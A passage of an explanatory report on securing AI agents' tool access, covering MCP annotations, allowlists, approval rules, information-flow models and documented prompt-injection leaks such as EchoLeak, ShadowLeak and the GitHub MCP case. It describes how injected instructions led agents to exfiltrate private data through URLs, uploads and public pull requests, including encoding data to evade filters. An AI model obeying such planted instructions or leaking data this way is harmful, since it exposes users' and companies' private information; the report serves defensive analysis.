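Four agents read embedded content from another origin: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The other three did not read embedded pages, even from the same origin. Edge was one of those three, but its agent was the only one that read tabs from different sites without asking. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

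The researchers carried out a theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, showing that a page could use the agent to take content from a different site embedded in it, and that an embedded page could take content from the page around it. Theft by an embedded page is more worrying in practice because many websites embed advertisements written by strangers. The other three agents that read across origins could also type into pages when the user asked, so they had the abilities the attack needs, but they refused a simple request to do what the page instructed.

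Roesner and Kohlbrenner were not trying to write sophisticated injections, so these refusals do not show that the agents would resist a determined attacker. The two researchers argue that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full injection attack. That describes the experiment fairly, since the user told the agent to follow the page, but it does not address their argument about what happens if an injection succeeds.

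Data also crossed between sites without an attack. Several agents keep a memory of past chats, and Comet combined pages the researchers had visited earlier to correctly list the animals that a fictional Alice liked. A malicious page could plant a false fact in such a memory, such as a wrong telephone number for a bank, and the agent might repeat it long after the user had left the page.

Chrome with Gemini read embedded pages from other origins about two months after Parker described Origin Sets, probably because the first version did not track which sites the agent could read. The companies have had most of a year to change their products since the tests, so the results are better evidence about the designs than about any browser's current behaviour. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers until developers work out a secure design.

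### Connector groups in Microsoft Power Platform

A company can also separate destinations before an agent runs. Microsoft Power Platform is a family of products for building apps, automated workflows and agents, and it reaches other services through connectors. Under its data policies, an administrator puts each connector in the Business, Non-business or Blocked group. Nobody can use a Blocked connector, and no single app, workflow or agent can combine a Business connector with a Non-business one. Since 2025 Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. A maker cannot publish an agent that breaks a policy. The policies also cover MCP servers, because Copilot Studio reaches those through connectors.

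The groups do not need to match any of the four lines. An administrator can put an outside payroll provider in Business and a public social network in Non-business, which roughly sorts services by whether the company trusts them with its data. An agent that can read the payroll then cannot have a tool for posting to the social network, regardless of any injected instructions. This is stronger than a rule for each call because no agent can have both tools.

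If the mailbox, files and tickets are in Business and general web access is in Non-business, the support assistant cannot check the courier's tracking page. The administrator could move web access into Business, but that removes the separation for every agent under the policy. The grouping also doesn't prevent leaks within a group. A typical mail connector can read the company's inbox and send messages to any address. It belongs in Business because employees need it for work, but an agent with that connector and the file store can email a confidential document to a stranger without breaking the policy. Administrators can block individual connector actions, such as sending, but then the assistant can't reply to customers.

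### Four ways an allowed destination fails

A domain allowlist gives everything at an address the same trust, even though a site like GitHub holds both private code and pages that anyone can read. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak through GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posted an issue in a user's public repository. When the user asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent followed instructions in the issue, read the user's private repositories and put information from them into a pull request on the public one. Every call went to GitHub with the user's own permissions, so a domain allowlist would have allowed all of them.

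*SPIDES* (2026) reports a controlled test of the same weakness on a simulated social network. A direct message contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The agent ran under a defence that requests approval whenever data moves to a different origin. Because the message, the address and the profile all shared one origin, the defence requested no approval, and the agent disclosed the address in all 25 runs. In another test, the same defence requested approval for a harmless transfer between sites in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. The scenarios were chosen to expose this problem, so the figures don't indicate how often it arises in ordinary browsing.

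An allowed service may also accept uploads to someone else's account. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a case in October 2025. Claude's feature for running code had a network setting intended for downloading software packages, and its allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API. That API accepts file uploads and stores them in the account of whoever owns the API key in the request. Rehberger showed that injected instructions could make Claude upload a user's file with the attacker's key, which put the file in the attacker's account even though the request went to a company the user already trusted with the data.

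Better protection for the user's own keys would not have prevented this. Claude Code, for example, can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the real key on requests to approved hosts. Anthropic designed this to keep the command from having access to the real key. But a command that supplies a different key has no placeholder to replace, so its request would go through like any other to an allowed host.

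Domains can also change owners while they are on an allowlist. In September 2025, Noma Security described an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Salesforce's list of trusted domains still included one whose registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. They could then have the agent send customer records to that domain in a request for an image. Salesforce took back the domain and tightened its control over the addresses that agents can use. People approve a domain based on who owns it at the time, but the software checks only the name, so someone has to recheck the owners periodically.

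Noma's researchers entered their attack instructions in a web form for enquiries from potential customers. Salesforce stored the enquiry in the company's internal customer database, where the agent read it when an employee asked about it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point to a similar demonstration in which the attacker's text arrived in the description of a calendar event. OpenAI's guidelines would allow a calendar tool to set openWorldHint to false because a user's calendar is a private account, but anyone who can send the user an invitation may be able to add text to the calendar.

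SEAgent's separate label for unfiltered text helps here only if the rules use it well. Ji and colleagues' rule against injected tool results applies only when the source is both EXTERNAL and unfiltered. A hosted mailbox meets both conditions. If a customer's attachment is saved to the local disk and opened with a LOCAL file tool, the rule doesn't apply, even if an administrator has correctly labelled that tool's output as unfiltered. The administrator could fix this by dropping the EXTERNAL condition, but more calls would then be blocked after the agent has read ordinary files.

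### Recipients and accounts

In the GitHub leak and in Rehberger's attack, data reached the wrong recipient through an allowed domain. A domain identifies the service that carries or stores the data. Whether a transfer is a leak depends on who can read the data afterwards, which on a large service depends on an account, a repository's visibility or an address in a "To" field. A rule that names the recipient can allow a message to the company's accountant and block the same message to a stranger who uses the same email provider.

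This rule is easy to write for some tools. The send_email tool takes the recipient as a separate argument, so the client can compare it with a list before the call runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that SEAgent could check whether an email address belongs to a trusted domain. Domains work better here than in a network allowlist because a company usually controls who has an address at its domain. The check would be useless for a public email provider, so the administrator has to approve full addresses there.

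The recipient of a shell command is much harder to check. A key inside an encrypted request may identify the recipient, and an ordinary proxy can't see that key. The company can decrypt the traffic, or it can replace the agent's general network access with a narrow tool that uploads only to the company's own account. The server then holds the key, and the model can't supply a different one because the tool has no argument for it. Similarly, if the agent's GitHub token covers a single repository, an instruction injected into that repository can't make the agent use the token to read the user's other repositories.

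Lists of approved recipients need maintenance too. A mailing list can gain outside members, a trusted colleague's mailbox may forward messages elsewhere, and an owner can make a private repository public after the agent has written to it. A support team also has to answer new people, so a fixed list would block much of its work. The company could instead let the assistant reply only to the address the ticket came from.

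That rule would stop an injected instruction from sending a customer's details to an unrelated address. But an attacker can become an approved recipient by opening a ticket. The assistant should be allowed to send this person the refund policy but not another customer's order history. Both replies would go to the same address, so to distinguish them the client would need to track where the text of the reply came from.

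## Who labels the tools, how good the labels are, and what software does with them

Every rule about scope or destination works only if each tool is in the right class. In MCP, the server's author usually assigns the class, because the annotations are part of the tool's definition. A malicious author can label a tool that steals or destroys files as read-only, and the client can't tell from the label alone that it is false.

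### The dispute over untrusted hints

Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised this problem while the annotations were under review. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, which only sets a tool's display name. According to Model Context Protocol, the resulting specification is a compromise. It defines every annotation as a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how far to rely on a particular server's hints.

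Hosmer's rule is stricter than it needs to be, because a false label doesn't always help the person who wrote it. A client that believes readOnlyHint may skip the confirmation dialog, so a dishonest author gains by setting it to true. A client that believes destructiveHint shows a warning, so an author who falsely sets that to true only draws attention to the tool. A client can therefore act on a label that makes it more cautious, whoever wrote it, and needs to trust the author only when a label would make it less cautious. (A server that marked everything as destructive could still wear down the person who answers the warnings.)

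The protocol's maintainers also distinguish a hint, which informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which enforces a decision and which people can rely on as a guarantee. An icon beside a tool's name can depend on readOnlyHint, but a company that has promised its auditors that an agent can't alter the accounts needs a database role without write permission. The maintainers think that a proposal whose value depends on the label being true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

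The maintainers reported in March 2026 that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. In those clients, the requirement to distrust hints by default has little effect, because the user has installed every server the agent can call. Clients could trust some servers more than others, since a company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, while someone who installs an unknown server from the internet has very little.

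### New labels under discussion

None of the four behaviour hints records how sensitive a tool's data is. GitHub and OpenAI found such gaps when using MCP in production and together drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations. GitHub user kapil8811 has submitted trial code for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. A server could use these labels to declare that a tool handles health records, financial data or credentials, and to state where its inputs and outputs go and how severe its outcome could be.

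Another proposal, Tool Resolution, deals with tools whose effect depends on their arguments. Before a call, the client would send the intended arguments to the server and receive labels for that call alone. A file tool could then be labeled read-only when it lists a folder and destructive when it deletes one. This would prevent many needless warnings, but the client would still be trusting the server to label the call correctly.

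Model Context Protocol's April 2026 *Tool Annotations Charter* lists both proposals as drafts. It describes the work of a group that considers such ideas together but can only make recommendations. The next version of the specification is planned for March 30, 2027, and proposals must normally be final about two and a half months before a release. A label that is still a draft in mid-January will probably have to wait until September 2027.

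The July 2026 version also limits what labels in a tool's definition can do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. A server therefore can't mark a tool as risky only on the connection where an agent has just read something private. Either the server would have to send that warning with a tool's result, which is one option the group is considering, or the client would have to work out the risk itself.

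Some maintainers doubt that more labels would help. Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of a broader set of governance labels because he couldn't see how they would change a client's behavior. The maintainers now suggest asking how each proposal would do so. A sensitivity label passes this test because a client could hold outgoing email for approval after running a tool marked as returning financial records. But this protection fails if a careless or dishonest author omits the label.

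An organisation that runs both the servers and the client doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can put its own labels in the _meta field that MCP tool definitions already have, but other companies' clients won't act on them.

### How many tools carry labels

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often developers fill in the existing annotations. It uses a snapshot of the official MCP registry from July 27, 2026, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address and were left out because examining them would have meant running their software. Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They recorded the four hints for each tool without calling it, and kept an explicit "false" separate from a missing field.

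One publisher accounts for 45% of the tools in the census and fills in all four fields on every one of them. The results change a great deal without it:

| | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is a better guide for an administrator choosing among many authors' tools. If an agent has 20 tools drawn at random from that group, about 9 of them (20 × 0.472 = 9.4) would carry no label. The schema's defaults treat all 9 as external writes that may destroy data, including any that only convert currencies.

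Many of the resulting approval requests would be unnecessary. Outside the largest publisher, about half or more of the labelled tools are marked read-only. If the unlabelled tools are similar, at least four or five of the 9 only read, yet a client that requires approval for external writes would ask the user to approve those too.

Authors declare few tools destructive, but far more tools may be able to destroy data. Clients that use destructiveHint could also differ widely in how many tools they warn about, depending on how they treat tools with no label. A client that warned only about tools declared destructive would warn about 3.2% of the tools in the right-hand column. A client that applied the defaults would also warn about every unlabeled tool, for a total of at least 50.4%, more than 15 times as many.

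Popular projects don't seem to label their tools any better. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ranked MCP projects on GitHub by stars and took 100 servers, where 325 of the 1,856 tools (17.5%) had annotations. The researchers found the servers differently in the two samples, so the gap between 17.5% and 52.8% may not reflect popularity. Only 7% of the plain-language descriptions mentioned a security restriction or warned against misuse, so they didn't make up for the missing labels.

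Even complete and accurate labels would omit much of what an agent needs to recover from a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. MCP has no hint to indicate whether a client can cancel a booking or place a temporary hold before paying.

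### When the description and the code disagree

A label can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code. In their example, a tool's description offers only a weather query, but its code also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An administrator who relied on the description would class the tool as a read, although it also writes and sends data out.

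The researchers built a checker that collects a tool's code, including the project's own functions that it calls, and gives it to a language model with the tool's description. The checker asks the model whether the code and description are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the checker asks the model to weigh the reasons for each and decide.

The results depended heavily on whether the question asked about consistency or inconsistency. In a test on 400 real tools that the researchers had also checked by hand, asking only about consistency found just 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. The full procedure found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

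The 400 tools came from a larger run of the checker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. The checker found mismatches in 1,907 of these tools (9.93%), and 35.0% of the servers had at least one. Most of these mismatches are not security problems in themselves. The most common kind, about a third of the total, was a description that listed a feature the code didn't have. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. These include changes to stored data, heavy use of computing resources and the transmission of sensitive data.

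The true number of mismatches is probably higher. The hand-checked tools included 200 that the checker had passed, and 5 of those were mismatched. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 380 of the roughly 15,000 tools it passed in the full set. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare.

The study tested descriptions, not annotations, so it doesn't give an error rate for readOnlyHint. But the same developers usually write both, and a developer who adds a feature without updating the description may well forget to update the annotation too. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so an administrator who finds one misleading description has reason to check the server's other tools.

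### Labels written by a language model

An administrator who doubts the tool authors' labels can have a language model write new ones. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a system called MCP-SEC to label 12,230 tools by whether they can bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The language model worked from each tool's name, description and argument schema, and three reviewers judged its answers by majority vote.

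The model had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0% against the reviewers' labels. About one in seven of the labels it assigned was wrong, but it missed only about one in fifty of those it should have assigned. For access control, wrongly assigned labels are better than missed ones, because a false alarm takes up a few seconds of someone's time, while a missed label may let data out.

These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The reviewers saw its summary and reasoning before they decided, and they spent an average of 21 seconds per tool, so they may have accepted some of its mistakes. The descriptions were also a limited guide to what the tools could do. The analysis of descriptions flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but when the researchers ran tools in a real client, they confirmed a risky capability in only 1,062. Some of the others may have failed for unrelated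 reasons, such as needing an account that the researchers didn't have.

SEAgent's developers made a smaller but more independent comparison, in which OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators separately labelled 80 tools from a research benchmark. The developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Label | What it records | Kappa |
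|---|---|---|
| Object | Whether the tool acts on local, external or physical systems | 1.00 |
| Integrity | Whether the output may contain malicious text | 0.92 |
| Action | Whether the tool reads, writes or executes | 0.89 |
| Privacy | Whether the output is personal | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | How serious the operation's impact could be | 0.77 |

The perfect score for the object label suggests that destination class is easy to assign once everyone uses the same definition. Sensitivity takes more judgement, and agreement on it was lowest. For example, the annotators rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead a user to a phishing site, but the model rated it low. SEAgent's rule against injected tool results covers only operations of moderate or high sensitivity, so a tool wrongly rated low is exempt from it. The developers therefore recommend that a person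 review the model's labels.

Neither system solves the trust problem, because the model relies on a description that the server's author wrote, and a false description can mislead the model just as a false annotation can mislead a client. Checking the code, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this problem for open-source servers. But a company that connects to someone else's remote server usually can't see its code.

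### From a label to a decision

Whoever supplies the label, the client can allow a call the model requests, ask a person or block it. Clients differ in how they choose, even when their settings use the same words.

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems, has allow, ask and deny rules that match tools by name. The administrator decides what each name means for security, so the rules don't depend on a server's annotations. Some of the names make this easy, since there are separate tools for read and write commands. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that the agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. What happens next depends on whether the agent is in Review mode or Autonomous mode:

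| Matching rule | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The agent blocks the call | The agent blocks the call |
| Allow | The call runs | The call runs |
| Ask | The agent waits for approval | The call runs |
| None | The agent waits if the tool requires approval by default | The call runs |

An administrator's ask rule for deployments does not ensure that a person sees every deployment. In Autonomous mode, the agent approves the call itself. Even in Review mode, any user can override the ask rule for a single conversation by adding an allow rule. Microsoft presents this as a way to skip approval for a tool the user has already checked.

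Anthropic's kit for building agents resolves the same conflict the other way by checking ask rules before allow rules. An administrator who copied rules unchanged from one product to the other could therefore lose an approval step.

A deny rule is safer in Azure SRE Agent, since users can't override it with an allow rule. But administrators can write hooks, which are scripts or model-based checks that run before the rules. If a hook allows a call, the agent skips even the deny rules. Only administrators can write hooks, and Microsoft logs each override, but an administrator who wants a firm limit still has to check the hooks as well as the rules.

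Open-source clients vary even more. Majeed and colleagues describe three. NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog asking the user to allow or cancel the call before the tool runs. 5ire lets the user choose to run a tool once, always or never. Someone who chooses "always" after seeing one harmless call also approves later calls with different arguments.

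### NVIDIA's three layers

If the label is the only safeguard, a wrong label is enough to let a harmful call through. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* avoids this by requiring three independent layers to agree before an agent can act:

1. Network reach: the destination is on an allowlist.
2. Service login: the service accepts the credentials, and their permissions cover the request.
3. Action class: the agent's configuration permits this kind of action on this service.

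A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the passwords and tokens and makes calls for the agent, so the agent never has the secrets. The agent also has only some of the user's permissions.

If someone wrongly classes update_ticket as a read, the action layer lets the support assistant use it without review. But the ticket system still refuses the change if the assistant's login can only read tickets. If a tool's hidden code tries to send data to an unknown server, the network layer blocks it, provided the tool runs inside the network boundary. This protection works only if different people or systems set up the layers. If an administrator generates all three from the same list of labels, one mistake in the list can weaken all of them.

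NVIDIA recommends a baseline for each kind of service. For email, the agent may search, read, summarise and draft, but a person reviews each message before the agent sends it. For ticketing systems, the agent may draft an update, but a person reviews any change to a ticket's state. On the internet, the agent may access only destinations on an explicit allowlist. Drafting is a useful category to add to reading and writing because it lets the agent do most of the work before anything takes effect.

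These permissions apply when the inputs are trusted and a person will use the output. NVIDIA requires human review whenever the agent handles untrusted data, and nearly everything in a support mailbox is untrusted. Read literally, the rule requires a person to review even the assistant's summaries of customers' messages. A company might reasonably relax this for summaries that only staff will see, but it would then rely on staff to notice if an injected instruction distorted one.

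The three layers also can't catch misuse of a service the agent is supposed to use. An injected instruction could make the assistant draft a reply that contains another customer's address. The mail server is on the allowlist, the login is valid and sending is permitted after review, so whether the address leaks depends on the reviewer.

### How much human approval adds

Many clients run tool calls without a reviewer's approval. Majeed and colleagues found that 37.2% of applications had a blocking approval step and 77.2% let users list in advance which servers or tools are active. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of the applications, combined such a list with logging but had no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so nothing in the client prevented the model from calling any connected tool.

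The sample covers open-source projects on GitHub, and not all of them are assistants for ordinary users. Developers use about a fifth to build or test AI systems, and another tenth manage connections to MCP servers, where an approval dialog might make little sense. The share of assistants without an approval step may therefore be lower than the overall 62.8%. The researchers examined code and didn't watch people use the clients, so a client counts as having human approval even if its users click "allow" without reading.

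Approval prompts often give people little information. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol reported that no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. A person could therefore approve a call to a tool marked as destructive without seeing the mark. The closest thing to such a filter in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which only about 17% of users enable. Many of the others need an agent that can write, but the low uptake still shows that an optional safeguard protects only a minority of users, even when it takes a single setting to turn on.

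According to MCP's maintainers, developers who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has. Poor labels make matters worse for both groups. A client that follows the cautious defaults would ask for confirmation before using roughly half of the tools outside the largest publisher, including many that only read, which gives people a reason to turn the prompts off.

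Even with perfect labels, a person may get more approval prompts than they can check carefully. If the support assistant handles 200 tickets a day and needs approval for one ticket update and one email per ticket, someone has to make 400 decisions a day. A reviewer can quickly spot an unfamiliar recipient, but it takes longer to notice that an order number in the third paragraph belongs to a different customer.

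## How a tool that only reads can send data out

To read a page on someone else's server, an agent first has to send that server a request, and the request can contain private data. "Read-only" means that a call changes nothing in the system it reaches, so a read-only call can still leak information. Many administrators would let fetch_page run without approval because it only reads. A person who approves the support assistant's emails can at least see what is about to leave the company, but nobody would check fetch_page's requests before they are sent.

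### What a request carries

Suppose a customer called Maria Lind writes from Leeds to ask why her insulin pump hasn't arrived. To check whether couriers in the area have a backlog, the assistant uses fetch_page to open search results for "courier delays Leeds insulin pump Maria Lind". The search company now has a record that someone of that name is probably waiting for an insulin pump, because the assistant put more of the customer's message into the query than the search needed. The leak involved no attack, ticket change or email.

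An external read can send data out as well as bring it in, because a web request gives the server the full address of the page, including any search terms in it, and headers that can describe the software and identify a returning visitor. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. Encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers, but not from whoever runs the server.

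The HTTP standard classifies such a request as safe despite the server's log entry. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) uses a broader definition, under which a program modifies information if a later observer can notice a difference. The log entry meets that definition, so in Biba's terms fetch_page writes to every site it reads.

### Bell and LaPadula

Biba worked at MITRE, a research corporation that was helping the US Air Force design computers for users with different security clearances. His colleagues D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula had already written rules for confidentiality on such machines. Their model gives a security level $L$ to every subject $s$ (a running program acting for a user) and every object $o$ (such as a file). Biba restates the rules as two formulas:

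$$s \text{ observes } o \;\Rightarrow\; L(o) \le L(s)$$

$$s \text{ modifies } o \;\Rightarrow\; L(s) \le L(o)$$

The first rule, "no reading up", keeps a program with a low clearance from reading a secret file. The second, "no writing down", keeps a program with a high clearance from writing into a file that people with lower clearances can read. Together, the rules let information move only to the same level or a higher one, even if the program misbehaves.

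The second rule, which Bell and LaPadula called the *-property, guards against programs leaking secrets. A person cleared for secrets can usually be trusted to write an ordinary memo, but Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, explains that a program with a secret file and an ordinary file open together might copy from the secret file into the ordinary one. The ordinary file would then be mislabeled, and the system would lose control of the secret. In his refinement, each program has a current level. It may read objects at or below that level, append to objects at or above it, and both read and write only objects exactly at it.

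A web fetch both sends and receives information, so it most resembles Bell's combined read and write. After the assistant has opened a private message, it could fetch only from sites entitled to see that message, which excludes all public websites.

Bell exempted a program from the *-property if someone had shown that it would not mix information of different levels. Nobody can show this for a current language model, because it produces each request from everything in its context. The *-property therefore has to apply to agents.

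### Biba and Denning

Biba noticed that one set of levels could not protect both secrecy and accuracy. His example was a database of transport routes. Many programs needed to read it, but almost no one could be allowed to change it, because logistics planners would depend on it in an emergency. Similarly, any customer may read a company's refund policy, but an outsider must not be able to change it.

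He therefore gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level, $I$. His strict integrity policy is the mirror image of Bell and LaPadula's rules:

$$s \text{ observes } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(s) \le I(o)$$

$$s \text{ modifies } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(o) \le I(s)$$

In words, a program may not read material less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. For an agent, the first rule would keep out web pages written by strangers. Biba also described a gentler version, the low-water-mark policy, which allows the reading but lowers the reader's level afterwards:

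$$I'(s) = \min\{I(s),\, I(o)\}$$

Under this policy, the assistant could read a courier's web page but could not change the company's tickets afterward. Biba proved that no chain of reads and writes could carry information to a place with higher integrity than where it started. He also found the policy disagreeable to work with, because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and could recover only by starting again. For an agent, that would mean starting a new session.

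Confidentiality and integrity rules both restrict where information may flow. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put such restrictions into one general form. She wrote $A \to B$ if information of class $A$ may flow into class $B$. A process of class $p$ may read an object of class $a$ and write one of class $b$ only if

$$a \to p \to b$$

Sometimes neither of two classes ranks above the other. In one of Denning's examples, each class is a set of properties, such as medical, financial or criminal, and information may flow only to places that have at least the same properties. If a program combines a medical record of class $A$ with a financial record of class $B$, the result belongs to the smallest class that covers both, written $A \oplus B$. The classes form a lattice, which means that every pair has such a least upper bound and also a greatest lower bound.

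Denning observed that most access controls of her day checked each access without considering where the information could go next. Her model separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on. The support assistant may well have the right to read Maria Lind's message, but this doesn't give it the right to send details of her purchase to a search engine. Unlike labels on individual tools, Denning's model also guarantees that any sequence of operations respects the flow relation if each operation does.

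### What enters and leaves through each cell

The table shows what data each of the four categories can bring into the agent's context and what it can let out.

| Category | Example | Can bring in | Can let out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal read | search_files, read_inbox | Private data, and outsiders' text stored inside the company | Search terms, to people who run the internal system |
| External read | fetch_page | Untrusted content | The address, search terms and headers, to whoever runs the site |
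| Internal write | update_ticket | A confirmation or an error message | The text written, to anyone who can read the record |
| External write | send_email | A delivery notice or an error message | The message and its attachments, to the recipient |

Suppose company data ranks above public data in secrecy, the company's own text ranks above outsiders' text in integrity, and the assistant starts at the company's level in both. Under the classical rules, emailing a stranger violates confidentiality because it writes to a lower secrecy level. Opening a stranger's message with read_inbox violates the strict integrity rule because it reads from a lower integrity level. A single call to fetch_page violates both rules because it sends a request to a public server and reads back an untrusted page.

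An external read can both bring in untrusted content and send out private data. A web page can contain an injected instruction, which the agent can obey by calling the same read-only tool again. If the context already holds private data, the attacker needs no other tool to extract it.

The classical rules would prevent this, but they would also stop the assistant from replying to customers or checking a parcel. Companies have mostly chosen narrower controls, often after researchers demonstrated a leak.

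### EchoLeak: the reply as a sink

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single crafted email could make it disclose data from its context to an outsider, a flaw they named EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its removal of links. The attacker needed no account, and the user didn't have to click anything.

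The EchoLeak attack sent private data out in a web address. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* places it in a family of attacks, already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into the address of a link. When the address is for an image, the application requests the image to display the reply, and that request carries the data to the image's host.

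Copilot didn't have to call a sending tool or any external tool for this to work. The software that displayed its answer made the request, so a permission check on tool calls would never have run. In such an application, the reply is itself a sink, because displaying it can send data out.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers didn't need to take any action and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

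### ShadowLeak: a fetch from the vendor's own servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent browses the web to write reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a crafted email in a user's inbox made the agent take an employee's name and address from another message and include them in the URL of a page it opened. That call to the browsing tool was enough to send the data out.

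The model refused Radware's first, direct attempts, but Radware eventually reached a 100% success rate in repeated tests, so the earlier refusals were poor evidence that the agent was safe. The successful version sent the personal details in encoded form, so a filter that looked for plain names and street addresses in outgoing requests would have missed them.

Unlike the image request in EchoLeak, this request came from OpenAI's servers. A company can filter traffic from its employees' browsers, but it could not see or block this traffic. ChatGPT already restricted the images it would display, but Radware found no limit on the addresses the agent could open directly, even though opening an address sends the same kind of request as loading an image.

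Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on September 3.

### The same channel in 2026

Leaks through web addresses continued in 2026. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), in which data left through the address of an image. The weakness was in when the application displayed HTML while the reply was still arriving. Another 2026 flaw, Reprompt, sent data out through requests that Copilot made itself, without displaying an image.

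trackr.live argues that filters on incoming text are useful but make a poor security boundary, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Outgoing requests are easier to enumerate. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt support this, since each got data out in a different way but still needed some software to contact a server.

The request that sends data out may come from software that belongs to neither the agent's developer nor the user's company. The security company PromptArmor warns about chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch linked pages to show previews. If an agent posts a link containing private data, the app can send that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. An administrator who lists an agent's sinks therefore has to include any software that displays its messages.

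### Blocking remote images

The simplest fix for leaks like EchoLeak is to stop the application from loading images from outside servers. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023, after a report of the same kind of leak, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft used a Content-Security-Policy header, which limits what the browser may load on a site, so the browser blocks the image regardless of what the model writes.

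Many applications instead keep a list of permitted image hosts, so that charts and company logos still appear. If a permitted host will fetch other addresses on request, data can leave through it. Even when images are blocked, data can also leave through links that a user clicks, previews in a chat app, or pages that the agent opens with its own tool, as in ShadowLeak.

### Limiting requests to GET

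An administrator can also restrict an agent's web requests to GET, which prevents it from submitting most forms or uploading a file in the body of a request. This works well against unwanted changes on sites that follow the HTTP standard, but it's weak against leaks because the agent can still put data in the address it requests. The standard recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for more than a thousand English words. The details leaked in ShadowLeak would have taken up a tiny part of that.

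A GET-only rule is still worth having because an agent that can't upload files needs many more requests to send out a large document, and a long run of strange URLs is easier to spot than a single upload.

### Serving pages from a cache

If the agent reads a stored copy of a page, the site's owner receives no request. If a crawler filled the store in advance, only the company that runs the store can see which page the agent requested. But if the store fetches missing pages on demand, the first request for an address still goes to the site, along with any data in the address.

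A store filled in advance can't supply pages that have just appeared or that change by the minute. The support assistant could use it to read a courier's refund terms, but not to find a parcel's current position. The store's operator also sees every lookup, so a company has to trust the operator at least as much as it trusts its search engine.

### Fetching only addresses already known to be public

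OpenAI's present design keeps live fetching but restricts the addresses. The company considered a list of trusted sites and found two problems with it. A trusted site may redirect the visitor to another one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records public addresses, as a search engine does.
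2. When the agent wants to open an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in this index.
3. If it finds one, the agent may load the page.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

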